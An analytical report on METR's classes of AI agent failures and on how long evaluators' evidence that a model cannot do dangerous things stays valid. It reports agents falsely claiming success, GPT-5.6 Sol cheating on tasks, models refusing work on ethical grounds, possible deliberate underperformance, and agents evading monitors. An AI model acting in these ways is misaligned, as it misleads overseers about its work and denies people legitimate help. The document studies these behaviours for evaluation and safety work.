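METR wanted to estimate what an agent could do after moderate further work on its prompts, tools and training, without doing all of that work first. So it read the failed runs and treated each failure according to how easily someone could fix it.

A *spurious* failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability. A little extra training, a better scaffold or a bug fix removes it, and the same fix works on almost every task. Examples include refusing on ethical grounds, waiting for a confirmation that will never come, and submitting an unchecked answer with most of the token budget left. A *real* failure, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. A *tradeoff* failure has an easy fix for one kind of task, but the fix may hurt performance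 on another. If an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, the evaluator can tell it to check less, but it may then miss mistakes on other tasks.

According to METR, a bad habit is probably spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge can spot and correct it, GPT-4 can learn to recognise it reliably, and it keeps occurring in the same direction. An agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bias, which a sentence in the prompt might correct. METR counts it as a real failure if an agent's estimates of token use are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, because the agent lacks a skill. Missing knowledge is spurious if the same text would supply it in every prompt, as with today's date, and real if each task needs its own hint.

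How a failure is classified affects the agent's score. For a spurious failure, the evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures that persist after a good-faith attempt to fix them still count as failures, and evaluators can treat tradeoffs either way. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and half of its 60 failures are spurious, counting those as successes would raise its score to 70%.

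METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the classes behave as described. It also wanted evaluators to check their judgements later by having another team try to raise the score and by comparing the original projections with what agents eventually achieved.

### GPT-4o's failed runs

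In August 2024, METR applied the classes to an agent based on GPT-4o. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR judged 78 of these mistakes spurious (51%), 68 real (45%) and six tradeoffs (4%). It also sorted them into 17 types, of which these were the most common:

| Type of mistake | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | 43 | 28% |
| Flawed high-level plan | 25 | 16% |
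| Early return | 18 | 12% |
| Bad code | 15 | 10% |
| Misread a result | 12 | 8% |

METR calls it "early return" when an agent stops too soon. In one easy task, the agent had to find the English word that produced a given hash, a scrambled code computed from the word. It wrote a script to try combinations of letters, got no output, and submitted "fence" as its answer.

Looping isn't among the five most common types, so if it had its own type, it accounted for at most 12 of the 152 mistakes. That is far below its 39% share in METR's sample of GPT-4 1106 failures and could mean that looping was already declining before o1. But the annotators labelled the most important mistake rather than how the run ended, so if a bad plan led to a loop, they may have recorded only the bad plan.

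METR also wrote that it knew of no simple change, doable within a few hours, that would substantially improve the agent. This is in slight tension with the claim that half the failures were easy to fix. Perhaps there were many different spurious failures, each needing its own small fix, or perhaps METR called too many failures spurious.

### Patching ten runs by hand

METR tested the claim on a small scale. It took ten failed runs, from five tasks, in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. The researchers rewound each run to that point, had the model generate several possible actions and continued with the first one that avoided the mistake. They did the same whenever the agent repeated the mistake.

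Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the six that still failed ended in loops, where the agent repeated the same action or a slight variation until it ran out of tokens. This failure apparently hadn't shown up earlier because the agent had been quitting early, submitting an answer before it could get stuck.

The experiment supports the idea that some spurious failures were fixable, but it included only ten runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 12% to 74%. METR also reports no comparison group of unpatched reruns, and some of the ten might have succeeded on a second try without the patch.

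An automatic version of the fix looked feasible. GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, recognised the unsupported action in all 20 cases that METR gave it. However, every case contained the mistake, so the test doesn't show how often GPT-4 Turbo would have objected to a good action.

The result also suggests that counting every spurious failure as a success gives the agent too much credit. In the earlier example, if only 40% of the 30 spuriously failed runs succeeded after the fix, the agent's score would rise from 40% to 52%, not 70%.

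### o1-preview and o1

METR reportedly had about ten days to test o1-preview and o1-mini before OpenAI released them in September 2024. It found that they did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated. But it could not confidently put an upper limit on their capabilities, because a small amount of scaffold work had improved the agents substantially and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

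METR later tested an early version of o1. Readers discussing the results quoted a figure of about 70% for the share of failures that METR considered spurious. A METR researcher replied that its criteria for "spurious" were rather broad and covered many problems that small scaffold changes would not easily solve. The researcher estimated that about half of the spurious issues in earlier models could be fixed with little effort. If both figures are roughly right and the second also holds for o1, about 35% of o1's failures were easy to fix. That would still be a lot, but both figures are informal, and the 70% is less reliable than METR's published count for GPT-4o.

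Some of o1's "spurious" failures may have come from scaffolds that didn't suit it. Evaluators had used chat models in agent scaffolds for more than a year, while o1 was one of the first reasoning models. A rise from 51% to 70% therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that o1 was itself more prone to such failures than GPT-4o.

Government evaluators had similar trouble. The US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) jointly tested an early version of o1 that had problems calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. Some problems remained when they ran the full evaluation, so they used a separate set of practice tasks to make more changes, then reran it.

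With these changes, o1 solved 45% of the Cybench security tasks at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. On a UK set of tasks at the level of technically skilled non-experts, it solved 79%, compared with 90% for the best comparison model. Tool problems that the staff hadn't fully fixed could explain the lower score, or o1 may have been no better at those tasks. US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version of o1 better suited to tool use might score higher on many of the evaluations.

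METR's guidelines list formatting mistakes as spurious, which is consistent with the institutes' partial success in fixing them with prompts and error handling. But a fixed failure can return. Badly formatted output ended more than half of the database runs in AgentBench in 2023. Developers then trained their chat models to call tools properly, but the problem came back with an early version of the next kind of model.

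### What happened to each failure

METR listed specific behaviours, which don't correspond exactly to the four failures that evaluators recorded in 2023. The classes in the next table come from METR's closest examples, and the dates and measurements come from the studies already described.

| Failure | 2024 class | First report | First marked decline | Latest measurement | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
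| Repeating the same action exactly | Spurious | Spring 2023 | December 2024, with o1 | Five identical actions ended 1–2% of strong models' runs on office tasks (2026) | About 20 months |
| Giving up or pausing with budget left | Spurious | July 2023 | October 2024 to May 2025, Claude models only | 71% of incomplete BABA-Bench runs ended too early (2026) | 15–22 months for Claude; none for models in general |
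| Submitting work after too little checking | Spurious | By March 2024 | None | False claims of success in 60 of 102 failed runs that agents ended themselves (2026) | Not yet repaired |
| Persisting with a hopeless approach | Tradeoff | Early 2025, in Pokémon | Late 2025, by viewers' impressions | Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game but could still be stubborn (2026) | Unclear |
| Not getting past a reported error | Tradeoff | 2023 | From May 2024, by METR's impression | Main cause of persistent failure in 2.4% of Claw-Eval's model-task pairs (2026) | Unclear; improvement began after about a year |
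| Losing details in a summary | Tradeoff | By March 2024 | None measured | No direct measurement | Unknown |
| Missing a mistake that triggers no error | Mixed | 2023 | None | Agents caught their first mistake unprompted in about one run in seven (2026) | Not yet repaired |
| History outgrowing the context window | Mostly real | April 2023 | November 2025, by OpenAI's account | Loops after the window filled in at most 2.8% of failed command-line runs (2026) | About 31 months |
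| Not using information still in the prompt | Real | 2023 | None on long tasks | Models from December 2025 failed most tasks with 128,000 tokens of data | Not yet repaired |

METR classed difficulty compressing everything important into the context window as a real failure, but running out of space because the scaffold cut too little as a tradeoff failure. Missing a silent mistake has no single class because it has several causes. In METR's scheme, it is a tradeoff failure if the agent guesses when it should look something up, and a real one if the agent lacks the expertise to see that its answer is wrong.

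### Did the real limits last longer?

The clearest comparison supports METR's classification. METR classed repetition as spurious, and exact repetition was rare in o1 nine months after the guidelines appeared. It classed trouble using earlier context as real, and this still caused failures in models released at the end of 2025, more than two years after researchers first described it. Overflow, which was mostly real, took longer to fix than exact repetition.

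Premature stopping fits the forecast less well. GPT-5 came out 17 months after the guidelines and still paused constantly to wait for a user, a behaviour that METR had listed as spurious. This was probably easy to fix, since a scaffold could reply "continue" whenever the model paused. But METR's classes predict how much effort a fix will take, not whether a developer will make it. METR had also noted that the best behaviour for a company's main product may differ from the best behaviour in an evaluation, and a developer has little reason to remove pauses that chat users like.

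Weak checking casts more doubt on METR's list of spurious failures than on its tests for identifying them. The guidelines describe an agent submitting its answer unchecked, which almost anyone reading the transcript could notice. By 2026, the strongest agents in DeployBench had usually tested something before falsely reporting success. When GPT-5.3-Codex ran a toy example instead of the AdaLoRA paper's training script, a reader needed some knowledge of the software to see that the check was too weak. The failure therefore no longer met METR's test for being spurious. An evaluator in 2024 could reasonably have expected agents to start checking their work without expecting the checks to be good enough.

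The repair date for overflow is also doubtful. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had trained to work with compaction. Its 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction seemed to do worse, and OpenAI's Codex scaffold did much worse, with an estimated horizon of less than an hour. METR couldn't run all three on exactly the same tasks, and it had spent far less time refining the compaction scaffold than its usual one. Still, the agent gained only modestly from using more than 5 million tokens per attempt, although it was allowed 32 million. Compaction lets an agent keep running, but there was little sign that it helped the agent succeed on these tasks. If overflow was fixed later than the table says, or hasn't been fixed, the gap between real and spurious failures is larger than the table suggests.

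The tradeoffs show no clear pattern over time, but some matched METR's description. METR listed both giving up on an approach too easily and sticking with a hopeless one too long, and warned that correcting either could cause the other. Viewers of Claude Plays Pokémon saw both failures in Opus 4.7.

### Why the forecast is hard to score

There are very few failures to count. If two spurious failures and two real ones were fixed in random order, both spurious ones would be fixed first one time in six. The failures also aren't independent, because the same training can affect several at once.

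METR's predictions were also vague. It gave no deadline for fixing spurious failures and no threshold for calling one fixed. It defined a real failure only as one without an obvious fix, so a developer fixing one the next month would hardly have proved METR wrong. METR therefore made a firm prediction only about spurious failures, and even an "easily fixable" failure might have persisted because developers didn't try to fix it.

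METR did not use the label "spurious failures" consistently over time. In 2024, it included laziness, refusals, bad formatting and bugs. When METR later reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the spurious failures it described came from faulty tasks, which had ambiguous instructions or required tools that the agent lacked. Leaving out seven of these tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The earlier problems may have become too rare to mention, but METR may also have been looking for something different, so a fall in "spurious failures" between the two evaluations would be hard to interpret.

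The most serious weakness is that anyone scoring the forecast now can choose between defensible comparisons that give opposite results. Someone who compares exact repetition with the use of earlier context would conclude that METR was right. Comparing GPT-5's pauses with OpenAI's fix for overflow would lead them to conclude that it was wrong, because overflow, the real failure, has a repair date and the pauses, the spurious one, don't.

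What evaluators count as success can also affect a score more than the capability they are trying to measure. When METR counted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success, the model's estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the same choice raised the estimate for the later GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.3 hours to more than 270, though METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure.

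A fairer test of the 2024 classes would start from the 152 GPT-4o mistakes, which METR labelled before anyone knew what later models would do. Evaluators could run newer models on the same tasks with the same scaffold and budget. Annotators who can't see the original classes could then check every run, including the successful ones, for each type of mistake. If the spurious mistakes disappeared sooner than the real ones, METR's judgement would deserve more trust.

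## How long evidence of inability stays valid

An evaluator who finds that an agent can't do something dangerous also needs to know how long that finding will stay true. In 2023, ARC Evals could only warn that better scaffolds or training might change its findings. Researchers have since explained the reasoning behind such findings in enough detail to show where these changes would invalidate it, and the growth in agents' abilities indicates roughly when that would happen.

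This reasoning is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades.

### The argument, premise by premise

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare a dangerous AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument claims that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. For an AI system, the claim is that it couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The argument has six premises:

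1. *Threats.* A red team, whose job is to look for ways to cause harm, has worked out how the system or its users could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them.
2. *Proxy tasks.* The red team has designed safe test tasks, and a system that fails them couldn't carry out the harmful plans either.
3. *Failure.* The system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. *Elicitation.* Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
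5. *Durability.* The system will go on failing while it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. *Competitiveness.* The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the system and its users will be.

Kinniment and colleagues supplied only part of this argument in their 2023 study. They identified a threat (autonomous replication), tested agents on twelve proxy tasks and recorded failures on the hardest eight. Their warning about fine-tuning and better scaffolds shows that they weren't claiming the last three premises.

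Later fixes undermine those three assumptions, which together imply that nobody will ever try harder than the testers did to make the system succeed. Clymer and colleagues doubt that a red team will find the best scaffold for a given task, so they suggest that the developer support the argument by showing a large safety margin, or by monitoring progress in scaffolds and withdrawing the system if it becomes dangerous. Withdrawal works only if nobody else has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

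*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, turns the argument into a template for cybersecurity. It starts from the claim that releasing a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim down into specific threats. The easiest are tested first, because a system that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. One threat is that the system lets a technically minded non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are security puzzles, and the safety case holds if the system's results stay below the level at which it could give such a person that much help.

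The template explicitly includes the vulnerable premise that the testers did not underelicit the system's abilities. To account for the most sophisticated attackers, testers should add tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. By this rule, METR could not have stopped work on GPT-4o in August 2024, when it judged half of the agent's most important mistakes spurious. Even testers who meet the standard can use only the techniques that exist at the time. Goemans and colleagues add that people who improve scaffolds may keep the improvements to themselves, and that governments may have private data for fine-tuning. They propose a cautious threshold to address both problems.

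*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a similar sketch, based on capability "red lines" that the system must not cross, but cautions that such a case might not be sound even for near-term systems. One reason for caution is that small doubts add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a seven-part fragment of the cyber template and found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. By the same arithmetic, 95% confidence in each of the six premises above gives only 74% confidence in all of them. Both calculations assume that the parts are independent and that the argument needs every one.

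### Two ways the evidence expires

Evidence of inability can expire when a new model replaces the one evaluators tested. OpenAI's first published finding about GPT-4 had this problem from the start because it covered versions that were already out of date. The finding is still true of the old model, but it is no longer evidence about the systems people use.

The evidence can also expire because better scaffolds and further training make the same model more capable. METR (2024) expected such gains to come from the developer, before its next round of evaluation, or from malicious or reckless outsiders, especially if they had stolen the weights.

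A developer can retest each new model before release and shut down an old one that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has published. Anyone can keep improving that model for years, so the original safety margin has to cover every later gain.

### A rough estimate

Suppose evaluators measure ability by time horizon. The safety margin m is the horizon at which an agent would become dangerous, divided by the horizon they measured. If the danger level is 20 hours and the tested agent has a horizon of five, m is 4. Let g be the factor by which later scaffolds and training raise the horizon beyond what the testers achieved, and let d be the time in which the horizon of new models doubles. After time t, the best agent's horizon is g × 2^(t/d) times the one measured. The evidence expires when that factor reaches m:

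validity = d × log2(m/g)

Estimates of the doubling time, d, have fallen considerably. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year, and noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024. It based the faster figure on only six data points. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

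| Doubling time | Validity with m = 4, g = 1 | Validity with m = 4, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 178 days | 89 days |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |

Each doubling of the margin m keeps the evidence valid for only one more doubling time. If g is as large as m, the evidence was never valid, because someone with better methods could have reached the danger level on the day of the test. For a published model considered on its own, there is no doubling time to include, so the evidence stays valid unless g reaches m.

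METR's experiment with GPT-4 suggests how large g can be. If success fell with task length as steeply as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, then improving the scaffold, which raised success from 30% to 38%, would correspond to a g of about 1.4. OpenAI's post-training, which raised success from 5% to 30%, would correspond to a g of about 8. An evaluator who tested only the raw model would have needed a margin of more than 8 just to allow for ordinary post-training. These conversions are very rough, because METR's tasks varied in much more than length.

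A scaffold that suits the model badly can also hide a large gain. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was at least 2.7 times as high in METR's usual scaffold as in OpenAI's, so an evaluator who had used only OpenAI's would have underestimated the model by that factor. With a margin of 4 and a doubling time of 89 days, the evidence would then stay valid for about 50 days instead of 178.

### Where the estimate breaks down

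The formula requires a danger level expressed as a time horizon, and nobody has established one. Even if someone did, a horizon measured on one kind of work might not apply to another. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

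An agent can also do some tasks well beyond its average ability. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the dangerous task is one the agent is unusually good at, it may be able to do it long before its average horizon reaches the danger level.

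METR chooses a scaffold for each new model and fixes spurious failures before the main test, so its doubling time already includes some progress in elicitation. For new models, g should cover only the gains METR's own effort missed, because otherwise some gains may count twice.

The doubling time is uncertain. METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, compared with 89 on the new tasks. Using the old figure would extend the first result in the table from 178 days to 218. The new tasks also raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. If an evaluator had calculated a margin of 4 from the old estimate, the true margin would have been about 2.6, and the evidence would have expired 56 days sooner than calculated. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and they can no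 longer expand it so quickly. Slower growth would make the evidence last longer.

Finally, the formula describes smooth growth, but ability rises in jumps when developers release models. One release could use up the whole margin the day after a test.

### Dated cases

UK AISI has tested models for several years, so its results can show how long particular findings lasted. Models' success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows similar changes in software and cybersecurity.

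| Ability | Earlier | Later | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication tests | Under 5% success | Over 60% success | Two years |
| Hour-long software tasks | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% success (2025) | About two years |
| Cybersecurity tasks | Apprentice level (2023) | Some expert-level tasks (2025) | About two years |

To compare the self-replication results with the formula, we can use the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The rise from 5% to 60% multiplied the odds by about 28, so they doubled about every five months if the pace was steady. A finding of inability with a fourfold margin in the odds would then have stayed valid for about ten months. That is within the range in the earlier table, although odds of success and time horizons are different scales.

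Despite the higher scores, UK AISI still judged models unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. The success rates come from controlled, simplified environments. UK AISI also designed the tests so that a model that couldn't do all the component tasks probably couldn't replicate, but a model that could do them all might still fail to combine them. As scores rose, the tests therefore lost much of their value as evidence of safety, but they didn't show that models could replicate.

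The cybersecurity results are more of a problem for the 2024 template, whose example sets the danger level at the skill of an apprentice. UK AISI's scale may define that level differently, and solving apprentice-level puzzles isn't the same as making a non-expert as effective as an apprentice. Still, a developer with a real safety case based on this threshold would have struggled to renew it in 2025. According to techUK, a trade association, UK AISI also found that better scaffolds consistently improved the cyber results, so g was above 1. But models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages.

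### When the tests reach their ceiling

An inability argument needs an upper limit on what a system can do. A test stops providing one when models can do most of its tasks. On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Evaluators can lose any reliable way to check the forecast well before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose the danger level is 40 hours, the measured horizon is 10 hours and the doubling time is 89 days. By the formula, the evidence stays valid for 178 days. But the horizon of new models will reach 16 hours after only about 60 days, so evaluators would be unable to check the forecast reliably for the last four months.

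METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, on 19 December 2025. If the danger level had been four times as high, about 19 hours, the evidence would have expired on 15 June 2026, with g at 1 and d at 89 days. Eleven days later, on 26 June, METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks (METR, 2026).

| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
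|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. So 11 days after the predicted expiry, METR could not tell from its test whether the model had passed 19 hours. METR also used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge the model's abilities.

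Even the narrowest interval, from 5 to 40 hours, spans three doublings. At 89 days each, that is 267 days of progress, which is longer than evidence with a fourfold margin would stay valid. With this much uncertainty, an evaluator can't tell from a single test whether such a margin exists.

UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* reaches a compatible conclusion for different reasons. It recommends less confidence in an inability argument as test results approach a threshold, because it then matters more whether the threshold is right, whether the tests represent the real danger and whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

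### Retesting on a schedule

Developers can renew evidence of inability when it expires. Clymer and colleagues propose that approval should cover a fixed period, after which the developer has to make its case again. The cyber template includes a procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change and another for taking the system offline in an emergency. Evaluators who test regularly don't need to predict which failure developers will fix next, as long as they notice the result in time.

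The formula shows how large a margin each schedule requires. The next table assumes that later elicitation doubles the agent's horizon.

| Time between tests | Margin needed, d = 89 days | d = 4 months | d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 8.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 12 months | 34 | 16 | 6.6 |

Annual tests would be reasonable at the old doubling time, but at the recent one an agent would have to be 34 times below the danger level for its result to stay valid until the next test. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's horizon, and its May 2026 update listed three recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for which it had published no horizon measurement.

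*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to treating a safety case as a document written just before release. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. METR (2025) similarly planned periodic risk assessments of whole companies, which would combine tests of the most advanced models with evidence of real-world effects, extrapolation and information from the companies.

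Retesting protects people only if someone acts on a bad result. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market. Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, the developer can't recall the copies, even if a new test shows that the model is dangerous.

### Trusting only limits with a known cause

A stricter policy would accept a failure as evidence of safety only if evaluators understood why it happened. They would then know what might end it and could watch for that change. In 2023, for example, an evaluator could work out from the size of the context window when an agent would begin to lose its history, and could see that longer windows or better ways of storing information would help. But the 2023 team could only guess that scaling wouldn't predictably fix loops, which offered little guidance on how long they would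 last.

A comparison by Feakins and colleagues supports this policy. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the work on AI safety cases instead presents a system as safe because its developer couldn't find a problem at the end of development.

However, a limit can be temporary even when its cause is understood. Developers understood context overflow well, which helped them work on it. Knowing the cause provides a warning sign, but the limit lasts longer only if the cause is hard to remove. METR tried to judge this difficulty by distinguishing spurious failures from real ones, with mixed success. The policy would also rule out most of the available evidence, since evaluators rarely know exactly why a model fails at a complicated task.

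### Relying less on inability

Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but expect the tests to work poorly for very capable systems. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work could probably also support itself financially and copy itself across the internet. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards prevent harm, or that the system can be trusted not to cause it.

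METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that a test just before release may come too late. Someone could steal the model as soon as the developer has trained it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security begins long before anyone uses a product. It recommends forecasting a model's abilities before training, testing it before widespread internal use, protecting the weights and telling the public more.

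METR called testing what models can do before release probably necessary, but not sufficient. Inability arguments would be hard to replace entirely, because an argument from safeguards contains one. If a developer relies on a monitor to stop harmful actions, it has to show that the agent can't evade the monitor, and a later model or a better scaffold could overturn that finding too.

One advantage of safeguards is that the developer can keep improving them. Suppose agents' ability doubles every four months, while improvements to the monitor double the ability needed to evade it every six months. The margin then halves every 12 months, because 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. Evidence with a fourfold margin would stay valid for 24 months, instead of the eight it would last if the monitor didn't improve. If the monitor improved as quickly as the agents, the margin wouldn't shrink at all.

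### Failures that outlast several models

The formula tracks average ability, but an inability argument requires only one necessary ability to be missing, and some abilities have improved much more slowly than the average. In 2023, agents missed mistakes that produced no error message, and they still did in 2026. In Pokémon, four successive Claude models got no further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An evaluator who expected every weakness to disappear as fast as METR's time horizons grew would have discarded the evidence of these weaknesses too soon.

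The case for continuing to use inability arguments is strongest when evaluators choose a weakness that has survived several generations of models despite serious attempts to fix it. Such a weakness is better evidence than one that has appeared in a single test. Real-world replication may be an example, since UK AISI still considered it unlikely after scores on the component tasks had risen above 60%.

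But a weakness can persist without making every attempt fail. The software-engineering agents that Rahman and colleagues studied usually overlooked their first mistake but still solved most of their tasks. An attacker can also try again. An agent that fails at a harmful task 95% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A persistent weakness therefore offers the most protection when a failed attempt alerts the defenders or uses up the only opportunity, and much less when an agent can retry unnoticed.
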